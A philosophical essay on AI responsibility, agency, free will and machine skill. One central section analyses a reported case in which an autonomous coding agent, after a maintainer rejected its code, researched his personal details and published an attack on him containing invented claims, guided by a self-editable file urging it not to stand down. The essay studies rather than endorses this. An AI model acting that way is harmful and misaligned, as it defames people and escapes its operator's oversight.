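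The comparison with employees also depends on knowing whom the system works for. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that AI agents have other principals in the background and that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with them. She wants lawyers to adapt the law's existing tools rather than abandon them. An airline's chatbot might follow the airline's instructions but also tend to please whoever is asking because of how another company trained it. A clerk can have divided loyalties too, but the airline can at least ask the clerk about them.

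### When there seems to be nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some machines create responsibility gaps, cases where we look for someone to hold responsible and nobody qualifies. He imagined a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. People are normally responsible only for what they could control and foresee, and the manufacturer could do neither, because the lift had changed its own program since the sale. Other philosophers reply that this is just an accident, and we shouldn't expect to find someone to blame for every accident.

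Gervais and Nay reply that we can look at the earlier decision to deploy the system. Under the American Model Penal Code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if they could not have predicted how the harm would come about. This closes the gap where the deployer knew of the risk and had no good reason to take it. It may not help with the lift, whose manufacturer had no particular reason to expect trouble. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses Bratman's theory of planning to divide interactions between user and system into pure tool use, collaborative planning and "autonomous drift". He leaves pure tool use to the ordinary law on defective products and warnings, and takes the law on people who act in concert as a model for collaborative planning.

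Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots create another kind of gap. Someone who makes a promise owes it to a particular person, who has a special right to complain if it is broken. Löhr accepts that today's simple assistants are proxies. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology and Alexa doesn't. But he imagines a later Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. It agrees to turn on the oven at six, and the owner comes home to cold food. Amazon had warned that the device would make mistakes while it learned, and its technicians find no defect. Löhr concludes that Amazon did not make this promise and that only Alexa can answer for it. He would prefer to extend our notion of responsibility to some chatbots. He thinks the only alternative is to admit that they don't really speak, which would leave us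 with no words for what they do.

Frankish's chat game offers a way to accept the second. If a chatbot only makes the moves that a cooperative speaker would make, we can describe its outputs without saying that it makes promises. A company can still owe something to a customer when nobody foresaw a particular sentence. Even if nobody at Air Canada foresaw the chatbot's reply, the airline owed Moffatt care over what its website told customers, and it had to pay.

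Löhr's oven case differs because it includes a warning. If the warning meant that the owner had no right to rely on Alexa, the cold dinner is bad luck, much as the promise of 100,000 yuan in Liang's case was not binding. But Löhr's imaginary manual also advertises Alexa as a companion that can run the kitchen, and it is hard to see why anyone would buy such a device without relying on it. Under Gervais and Nay's third factor, that advertisement would count against Amazon, whatever the warning said.

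## Did the agent that published an attack on a maintainer act on its own?

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on the software developer Scott Shambaugh, and for six days nobody admitted to running it. Most people who heard the story wanted to know whether the agent had acted on its own, by which they usually meant that no person had told it to do this. Philosophers have often required more for an agent to act on its own, for example that it governs its own motives or that it could have done otherwise.

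### The rejected code

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and helps decide which proposed changes to accept. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal because Matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he says he had written up the task for beginners to learn from, which took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anybody.

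The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". This was roughly true, but the agent also went through his past work to accuse him of hypocrisy, searched the internet for personal information about him, and speculated that he felt threatened. Shambaugh wrote in his first post that the agent also presented invented details as facts.

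Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model use tools on its owner's computer with little supervision. A few text files define each agent. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, one of them, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality, values and style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. Shambaugh published the operator's statement and Rathbun's SOUL.md. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before it was published, and to have sent the agent mostly short messages, such as "respond how you want". The first line of SOUL.md described the agent as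 "a scientific programming God", and later lines included "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech".

Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the post without instructions or approval, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are his own estimates, and he was the target of the post. He has good evidence against a human impostor. The agent, Rathbun, was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. It also produced posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched and written them.

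This evidence does much less to rule out an order from the operator, who could have sent one at any time during those hours. Nobody has published a log of the operator's messages to the agent. The only other evidence is a statement from an anonymous person with a motive to play down their part. One clause in it reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

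### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy in the engineers' sense means operating without human intervention, and it comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, divides it into five levels according to what is left for the user to do. The last column of the table applies their scale to the attack on Shambaugh.

| Level | Role of the user | What the user does | How the attack would have come about |
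|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and makes the decisions | A person asked for the post in a chat window |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | A person and the agent wrote it together |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | The agent asked how to respond, and a person suggested a post |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off risky steps | A person read the post and let it go out |
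| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent | A person found out afterwards |

(On this scale an "operator" is a user in close control, nearly the opposite of what Rathbun's operator claimed to be.)

If the statement is true, Rathbun was working at the fifth level, and the operator had put it there. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". This fits Feng and colleagues' view that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. The operator could have moved Rathbun down to the fourth level without changing the model or SOUL.md, by making the software hold each post until somebody approved it.

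Autonomy in the engineering sense is therefore a poor guide to self-governance. A thermostat can run unsupervised for years without governing itself. An employee who needs a signature for every purchase may have thought hard about what she wants from her life and live accordingly.

### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known modern account of self-governance in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He thought that people differ from other animals in caring about which of their desires move them to act. Someone who wants to take a drug has a first-order desire. If they would rather not have this desire, they have a second-order desire, and if they want a particular desire to be the one that makes them act, they have what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He compared two addicts, one of whom hates his craving and wants his desire to stay off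 the drug to win, so when he takes the drug he is moved against his own will. The other, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them wins.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If the addict's craving doesn't count as what he really wants, it is unclear why his wish to be rid of it should. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question.

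J. David Velleman traced the difficulty to the causal theory of action, in which a desire and a belief cause an intention, which causes a movement. He complained in 1992 that nobody in this story *does* anything. In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, but the man's remarks become more and more cutting, and the friendship ends in a quarrel. He later realises that old grievances had made him resolve to break with his friend, and that this resolve had sharpened his remarks. His desires caused an intention, which caused what he said, but he may well feel that his resolve, rather than he himself, ended the friendship. Velleman concluded that something in a person's mind must do the agent's job, which is to stand back from competing motives and side with the one that provides the better reasons. He thought a desire to act in accordance with reasons could do this.

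Bratman looked for an attitude that could represent the agent's own standpoint without a further attitude behind it. He found it in self-governing policies, which are general intentions about how much weight to give one's own desires in deliberation. An example is the drinker's policy of giving no weight to her urge to drink. According to Bratman, this policy has authority because it ties her life together over time. She keeps to it from week to week, and her other plans depend on it. It must also not conflict with her other policies of the same kind.

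Mele replies to Velleman that the causal theory only aims to explain intentional action. Someone who lights a cigarette against their own better judgement still lights it intentionally, even if we need another theory to explain the self-control they lack. If Mele is right, Rathbun could have attacked Shambaugh intentionally even if it had no more control over its motives than Frankfurt's wanton.

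### A file the agent may edit

OpenClaw agents seem to differ from thermostats and most chatbots in that they can rewrite the file that shapes their later behaviour. Rathbun's file, SOUL.md, ended with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." Somebody had certainly changed it, because the default version quoted by Shambaugh says the agent is "becoming someone", while Rathbun's called it a god of programming. It is hard to say who made the changes. The opening line misspells "you're" as "your", which suggests a person, but other lines read like a model's writing. The operator could not say which model had introduced or changed "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". In a quotation on Hacker News, the operator assumes that the file drifted after Rathbun joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Even then, people could have influenced the changes, since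 404 Media found a great deal of activity on Moltbook that clearly came from people posing as AI.

Even if Rathbun wrote those lines itself, editing the file isn't enough for a second-order volition. An agent may update its file only because the file contains an instruction to do so, as a pupil may keep a diary only because it was set as homework. On Frankfurt's account, the agent must also have preferred to act on one motive rather than another. Shambaugh describes the possible self-editing as a random walk, steered by the starting text and whatever the agent came across. People can change this way too, as when someone reads an angry forum every evening and becomes angrier each month without ever having wanted to.

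Resistance to the operator's edits would be better evidence. If the operator deleted both "Don't stand down" and an equally prominent line about keeping answers short, and the agent restored only the first, it would seem to have a preference about its own motives. The agent's notes would have to contain no copy of the restored line, because otherwise the agent might only be making its files agree.

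Rathbun comes closest to meeting Bratman's account. In the copy of the file that Shambaugh published, the line beginning "Don't stand down" also instructed the agent to hold its ground when it was right and not to let people or other AI systems bully it. This is a rule about how much weight to give pressure from others, which is the kind of thing a self-governing policy covers. Rathbun started each session with no memory of the last, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so the file did more than any one model to connect the agent's behaviour over time. As with the written plans of scaffolded agents, the policy would belong to the whole system rather than to the model.

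But the file also had a section headed "The Only Real Rule", which began "Don't be an asshole." On any ordinary reading, Rathbun broke this rule when it refused to stand down. An agent that governed itself by both policies would have had to notice the conflict and choose between them. We don't know whether Rathbun did, because nobody has published the reasoning it produced at the time. It later posted an apology, but this may not have reflected a change of mind, because it left the attack online and its operator had by then told it to "act more professional".

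The missing reasoning also makes it hard to apply Velleman's test. Shambaugh complained that the agent ignored the context of his decision, which is some evidence that it lacked a strong motive to side with the better reasons. But people with that motive also ignore inconvenient facts, especially when they have just been turned down.

### The same prompt a thousand times

We can also ask whether Rathbun could have done anything else. For a language model, part of this question is technical. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities by the formula

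*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is its probability, and the sum covers all the tokens. *T* is the temperature, a number that the developer or user sets.

Suppose a model replying to a rejection has only two possible words, "object" with a score of 2 and "accept" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "object" is *e*<sup>2</sup> / (*e*<sup>2</sup> + *e*<sup>1</sup>), or about 0.73. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 0.88. At a temperature of 2, the scores become 1 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 0.62. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "object" approaches 1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

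At temperatures above zero, the software usually selects each token using a pseudo-random number, which a fixed procedure computes from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same number, so even the step people call random normally follows from what came before it.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where no random number is involved. In September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at this setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that they got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 that he was born in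 "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a machine that kept three would add 1,230 and 23.4 and store 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of the additions therefore matters. In the number format that most programs use, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1.

The lab found that the output varied because of the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. This number depends on how many other people are using the server. It affects how the chip divides up the sums, and so how it rounds them. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one scores higher, and every later token depends on that choice. Many engineers had blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but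 the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

When the lab changed the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change made the software slower. In one test it took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a version that cut the slowdown from 61.5 per cent to about 34 per cent.

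So earlier events left none of the variation to chance. The server would give the same outputs again if it received exactly the same requests from everyone. Whether a given user read "Queens" or "New York City" depended partly on the requests other users were sending at that moment.

### Determinism and luck

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the standard argument that determinism would rule out free will. If determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature together with events before we were born. Neither is up to us, so their consequences, including our actions, aren't up to us either.

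Compatibilists think that people can be free even if determinism is true. Some held that a person could have acted differently if they would have done so had they wanted to. This condition may be too easy to satisfy. If the line in SOUL.md had been "Stand down politely", Rathbun would quite possibly have replied differently, but a thermostat would also have behaved differently with another setting. Later compatibilists therefore look at what produces the behaviour. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether it comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and responds to reasons, so that a good enough reason to act differently would have changed what the agent did.

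Derk Pereboom's objection to compatibilism fits Rathbun closely. He begins with a man whose selfish reasoning is controlled by neuroscientists, then describes a series of increasingly ordinary men, ending with one made selfish by normal causes in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that the first man isn't responsible for what he does, and that no difference between the cases is enough to make any of the others responsible. A compatibilist can reply that even the first man is responsible if he weighs reasons, or that freedom requires a history in which the person was able to question the values he ended up with. The second reply gives some reason to care whether an agent can edit its own instructions. An agent that examined the lines its operator wrote and kept or rejected them would have the beginnings of such a history, but one that only absorbed Moltbook's tone would not.

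Libertarians about free will (the term is unrelated to politics here) believe that people have free will and that it requires determinism to be false. Luck poses a problem for this view. In another of van Inwagen's examples, Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing in the past settles what she will do. God then returns the universe to the moment before her decision a thousand times and lets it run on. If she tells the truth in about 700 of the replays and lies in the rest, it seems to be luck that she told the truth the first time.

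The test with Feynman's birthplace looks like a small version of this, with 992 replays going one way and 8 the other. Nobody would say that the model exercised its freedom in those eight. Drawing the numbers from a truly random source, such as radioactive decay, would make the outcomes less predictable without giving the model more control over them.

Robert Kane replied on behalf of libertarians that luck matters less when the person is trying to do both things. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault. She is trying to make herself stop and also to make herself go on, so whichever she does, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. This reply would not apply to a language model just because it gives probabilities to two tokens, since giving "accept" a probability of 0.27 isn't the same as trying to accept.

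Some libertarians appeal to agent causation instead. Chisholm argued that when people act freely, they themselves cause something to happen, and that this isn't the same as an event inside them causing it. This would answer Velleman's complaint, since the agent is now part of the explanation. But C. D. Broad had already asked how something that exists all day can explain why an action happened at one moment rather than another. It also isn't clear that this removes the luck, because Alice would presumably still cause a lie in some of the replays. For Rathbun, it is also unclear what the agent would be, since the operator kept replacing the model and a text file seems an odd candidate for this kind of cause.

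### Whether AI systems have free will

Christian List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that these requirements for free will are too strong. He requires only that the system is an intentional agent, that it sometimes has alternative courses of action, and that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. Judges rely on roughly these conditions when they distinguish someone who plans a crime from a sleepwalker who causes harm. They don't require that the criminal could break the laws of nature or that he chose his own upbringing.

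List accepts that a computer is a mechanism but points out that people are made of mindless cells. To find out whether a system meets the conditions, he would ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it as meeting them. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the capacities are real, much as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence for gravity.

Some compatibilists drop the second condition. Dennett cited Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other", but still seems to have acted freely. List answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. List has argued elsewhere that agents can have alternatives even if physics is deterministic. The same beliefs and desires can exist in many slightly different physical states, which may lead to different actions,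 so what a person thinks and wants can leave more than one future possible.

The Feynman test illustrates this point. For the person who typed the prompt, two continuations were possible, although the complete state of the server allowed only one. But the test also shows how easy the condition is to meet. A tossed coin has two possible outcomes if we describe it only as a tossed coin, and one if we include the exact forces on it. List can reply that a coin has no beliefs or desires and so fails the other two conditions. That is correct, but it means that mostly those two conditions, not this one, distinguish agents from things like coins.

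Research on language models offers some evidence on the third condition. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's planned word "rabbit" with "green", it often wrote a different line, so an internal state made the difference. The 8 answers in 1,000 that said "New York City" show what failing the condition might look like. Other users' requests to the server helped determine the wording of those answers, and nothing the model represented about Feynman explains why it gave that answer those times.

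Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University, applied List's conditions to AI agents in 2025. His examples were Voyager, which uses a language model to play Minecraft, sets itself tasks and saves the skills it learns, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. According to the university's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he found that generative AI meets all three conditions. He argues that we can't understand or predict what such agents do without supposing that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this *functional* free will, and distinguishes it from physical free will, in which intentions would change the course of physical events. He doesn't claim that the agents have physical free will or that they are conscious.

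The most doubtful claim is that there is no other way to predict these agents. Spitenik is fictional, and its behaviour fits the explanation because Martela wrote it that way. Describing Voyager in terms of goals is clearly useful, but its software asks the model at regular points to propose a next task, and somebody who knows this can predict quite a lot without mentioning freedom.

List's conditions can show at most whether Rathbun was capable of acting freely. Even if the operator had ordered the attack, Rathbun could still have had a goal, a choice of methods, and states that shaped what it wrote, just as a hired thug acts freely when he takes a job. To learn whether it acted on its own on 11 February, we would need the log of messages.

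*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a different criticism of List. It accepts that AI systems may have functional autonomy but denies that this is free will, and argues that conflating the two helps developers shift blame onto their systems. It cites 2015 research by Joshua Shepherd in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they took the robots to be conscious. That finding concerns how people use the term, so List could accept it and still recommend a more useful definition. The worry about blame is stronger. Neuroscience News summarised Martela's study as implying that moral responsibility may move from developers to AI agents. But developers can remain responsible even if their systems act freely, just as a gang leader isn't excused because his thug acted freely.

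In a comment quoted by Shambaugh, Rathbun objected to the claim that its operator was responsible. It argued that a boss can correct or dismiss a subordinate, whereas "I can only operate within the parameters I was given." Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against giving it much weight, since the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself. If the remark about parameters was true, it was a reason to blame whoever had set them.

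## Is a chess network that never searches skilled?

Reading the reasoning Rathbun produced before it attacked Shambaugh would help us judge whether it governed itself. But people do many things well without reasoning first. A strong chess player with three minutes for a whole game often replies within a second, and the moves are still hers. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described a neural network that chooses all its moves in roughly this way. It beats nearly everyone at chess, but a calculator beats nearly everyone at arithmetic, and few people would call a calculator skilled.

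### Moves without search

Most strong chess programs search. Such a program tries each of its possible moves, then each of the opponent's replies, then its own answers, and scores the positions it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose move A gives a 90 per cent chance of winning if the opponent replies badly and 20 per cent if the opponent replies well, while move B gives 50 and 45 per cent in the same two cases. The program plays B, because a good reply to A would leave it only a 20 per cent chance.

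Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a network could play chess without searching. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, which searches, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and would have taken 8,864 days without parallel processing. They then trained networks to predict the estimate from the position and the move. During a game, ordinary software runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

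The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. It can't have solved them by looking up stored answers, as Block's machine does, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. The training data also contained about 57 estimates for every parameter.

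Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299, and most of its losses came from a single tactical blunder in the game. It sees only the current position, so it can't tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. A checkmate in three moves and one in five both got the top score, so it might start on one and then switch to the other. To prevent this, the software let Stockfish choose among the five best moves when they all scored above 99 per cent, so the system rated 2895 did occasionally use search.

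Other networks have since overtaken this one. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledged that networks of similar size from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, played better with less computation. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a later Leela network with 191 million parameters, and reports that full Leela programs, which combine such networks with search, have finished ahead of Stockfish in several tournaments. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the DeepMind networks again by playing them against Stockfish, and put the largest at 2505 and a middle-sized one at 2584.

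Search still makes a chess network much stronger. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rated 1,658 without it and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. By the usual formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent expects to score 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>) per game. With a gap of 1,593 points, the version without search would win about one game in 9,600 against the version with it.

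### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case. He opposed what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that acting intelligently means first considering truths about what to do and then putting them into practice. In an earlier paper he imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player might memorise them all and still play stupidly, because he also has to see which ones matter in the current position.

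His main argument is a regress. Considering truths is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. If acting intelligently always required considering truths first, nobody could begin, because considering those truths intelligently would require an earlier act of considering, and so on forever.

Leela Chess Zero's network proposes which moves its search should explore, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. If Leela needed a search to choose those moves, it would need another search to guide that one, and so on. So even its most carefully considered moves depend on judgements it makes without searching. But a program could also examine moves in a fixed order, which takes no judgement. This regress shows that considering has to stop somewhere, but it may stop at either a skill or a blind mechanism.

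For Ryle, then, the lack of search doesn't count against the network. But he also said that we don't call a well-regulated clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a well-drilled seal intelligent for performing its tricks flawlessly. He thought an intelligent performer has to apply standards as well as satisfy them. He described a drunk who happens to make the one chess move that wrecks his opponent's plan. Spectators will put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he would be unlikely to repeat the move in the same situation, wouldn't applaud it in another player, and couldn't explain it.

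The DeepMind network does fairly well by these tests. It would score the move just as highly if someone else made it, and would choose it again. It can't explain anything, since its only output is a score. It also relies on the surrounding software for the rules. When Ruoss and colleagues let it choose from every conceivable move, it chose a legal one on at most 10.5 per cent of boards, because they hadn't trained it on illegal moves. Another network, which they trained to name the best move directly, chose a legal one at least 99.5 per cent of the time.

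In "Knowing How" (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that Ryle's regress needs two premises: that doing something always uses knowledge of how to do it, and that using knowledge of a fact always involves considering the fact. The first is true only of intentional actions, since digesting food, for example, doesn't use knowledge of how to digest it. The regress therefore works only if considering a fact is also intentional, and the second premise is then false. In Carl Ginet's example, someone opens a door by turning the knob and pushing, using their knowledge that this opens the door without stopping to think about it.

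Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. Hannah, who can't ride, might watch a cyclist and know that the cyclist's way of riding is a way for her to ride, which seems to meet this definition. Stanley and Williamson answer that she doesn't think of that way of riding in a practical way. They compare her to a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire but hasn't realised that they are his own. Critics suspect that thinking of a way of riding "practically" just means knowing how to ride.

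If Stanley and Williamson are right, the network knows how to play chess only if it knows facts, so it needs something like beliefs. The DeepMind network is a good candidate for having them, because it estimates how likely a given move is to win. Separate software then plays the move with the highest score. If a programmer changed that software to choose the lowest score, the same network would reliably lose. We should expect this if the network's knowledge is factual, since people can use a fact for any purpose. Ryle could reply that the ability to play well belongs to the network and the software together, just as a plan written in an agent's notes belongs to the whole system.

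### Experts who don't deliberate

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who spent decades criticising AI research, went further than Ryle. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages of learning, from the novice who follows explicit rules to the expert who sees what to do and does it. They asked the chess master Julio Kaplan to play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, and they concluded that he hadn't needed to analyse the positions. Dreyfus accepted that experts deliberate when they have time and the outcome matters, but he thought that this mostly meant examining their intuitions.

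Dreyfus thought that computers, which follow rules, would never get past the middle stages. The DeepMind network follows no hand-written rules of strategy and responds to the whole position at once, so it resembles his expert in these respects. He would have pointed out that it skipped the earlier stages, since Stockfish did the calculating for it. He also held that people become experts only by caring whether they succeed, and nothing is at stake for the network.

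There is also evidence that human experts gain more from thinking than he allowed. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters made more serious mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones. Kaplan's games show only that he could play well without *consciously* analysing positions. His brain may still have been working out what would happen next, much as a driver can stop at red lights without being aware of it.

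### Looking ahead in a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such calculation inside an earlier Leela network with its search switched off. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network receives only the starting position and outputs the knight move. The researchers tested whether it also represents the rook move.

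The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer worked, then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original. Doing this in a middle layer for the square of White's *second* move, such as h4, typically lowered the odds on the correct first move enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Other squares had much smaller effects. Information also moved from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Setting just one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control such connections to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could read White's second move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a copy of the network with random parameters.

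As in the rhyme experiment, changing the representation changed the output. But Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles out of 900,000 that a weaker network failed and this one solved, so they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network and found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the player's fourth. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network choose the other.

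Whether the network deliberates depends on how much deliberation requires. Someone who deliberates considers what would follow from an option and compares it with others, and the network seems to do some of both. But a person can also keep a question open and spend longer on a hard one. The network passes every position through the same 15 layers, whether there is one sensible move or ten. A program that searches can be given more time, so in this respect it deliberates more than the network.

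Deliberation should also affect what one does, and here it sometimes doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move the network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the caution is sometimes useful. A player who sees a winning sacrifice and doesn't dare to play it goes against her own verdict. The network may not be doing the same, because it isn't clear that a middle layer's favourite move was ever the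 network's verdict.

These studies weaken the contrast between fluent and reflective action, which combines two questions. One is whether the agent's response depends on what would happen later, and the other is whether the agent works this out step by step and can stop to reconsider. The Leela network moves at once but still takes later moves into account, as a language model can when it plans a rhyme. So a human expert who says she just saw the move may be right that she didn't deliberate but wrong to conclude that she didn't look ahead.

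### Control, correction and transfer

If neither speed nor the absence of conscious thought rules out skill, something else has to distinguish a skilled player from a reliable device, and control is one candidate. The DeepMind network responds to whatever is on the board, so an unexpected move doesn't throw it off as it would a player who had memorised a sequence of moves. But it has no control over the course of a whole game, because it can't stick to one way of winning.

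Ryle thought that a skilled performer also detects and corrects lapses. The network can recover from a mistake. In one game, it preferred a line that Stockfish rated as bad, and on the next move it agreed with Stockfish. But it can't learn from the mistake, since training has stopped. Ruoss and colleagues warn that because its choices are deterministic, opponents might find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Failing to learn doesn't rule out skill, since a retired champion who has stopped improving is still skilled. A more serious problem is that the Leela network doesn't use information it could easily get. In 97 per cent of the puzzles where it abandoned the winning move, it rated the position after that move higher than the position after the move it played. A program that searched one move ahead could have detected this.

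Transfer to unfamiliar situations is the easiest of the three to measure. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size on the DeepMind data to predict Stockfish's preferred move. They removed every position with extra pieces, such as a third white queen, from the training data, then tested the network on such positions.

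| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The figure for shuffled starting positions looks worse than it is, because several first moves are usually about equally good. Whole games are a better test. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished third at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. On Lichess, where it also played people, its ratings for the two games were nearly the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on familiar patterns, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. The smallest DeepMind network, which played only against programs, dropped from 2054 at ordinary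 chess to 1539 at Chess960.

They also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last, though about 96 per cent of its moves were legal and it won 107 of its 500 games. It could apply what it had learned about how the pieces move almost anywhere, but much less of its strategy transferred. A seal that had only learned its tricks would do far worse, and a good human player who had just heard the rules of Horde would probably do better.

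### A robot at the table

Dreyfus thought skill depends on having a body, so a robot is a better test of his view than a chess network. Sony's table tennis robot Ace has an arm with eight joints. According to Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players*, nine cameras locate the ball and three other vision systems measure its spin. Ace learned by reinforcement learning without first building a model to predict what would happen, and NDTV's *This Robot Can Defeat Elite Table Tennis Players In Real Time* says it played thousands of simulated games. In April 2025, it won three of five matches against players with more than ten years' experience, winning seven of 13 games. It lost both its matches against professionals, winning one of seven games.

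Ace does well on control. It can return a ball that has clipped the net and changed course, which a machine that only repeated good strokes would miss. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that people's winning shots were stronger than their average shots, while Ace's winning shots were about as strong as its other shots. Most of the points it lost were to fast topspin shots. By December 2025, Sony had refined the robot, and it had beaten three of four new opponents, including one of two professionals.

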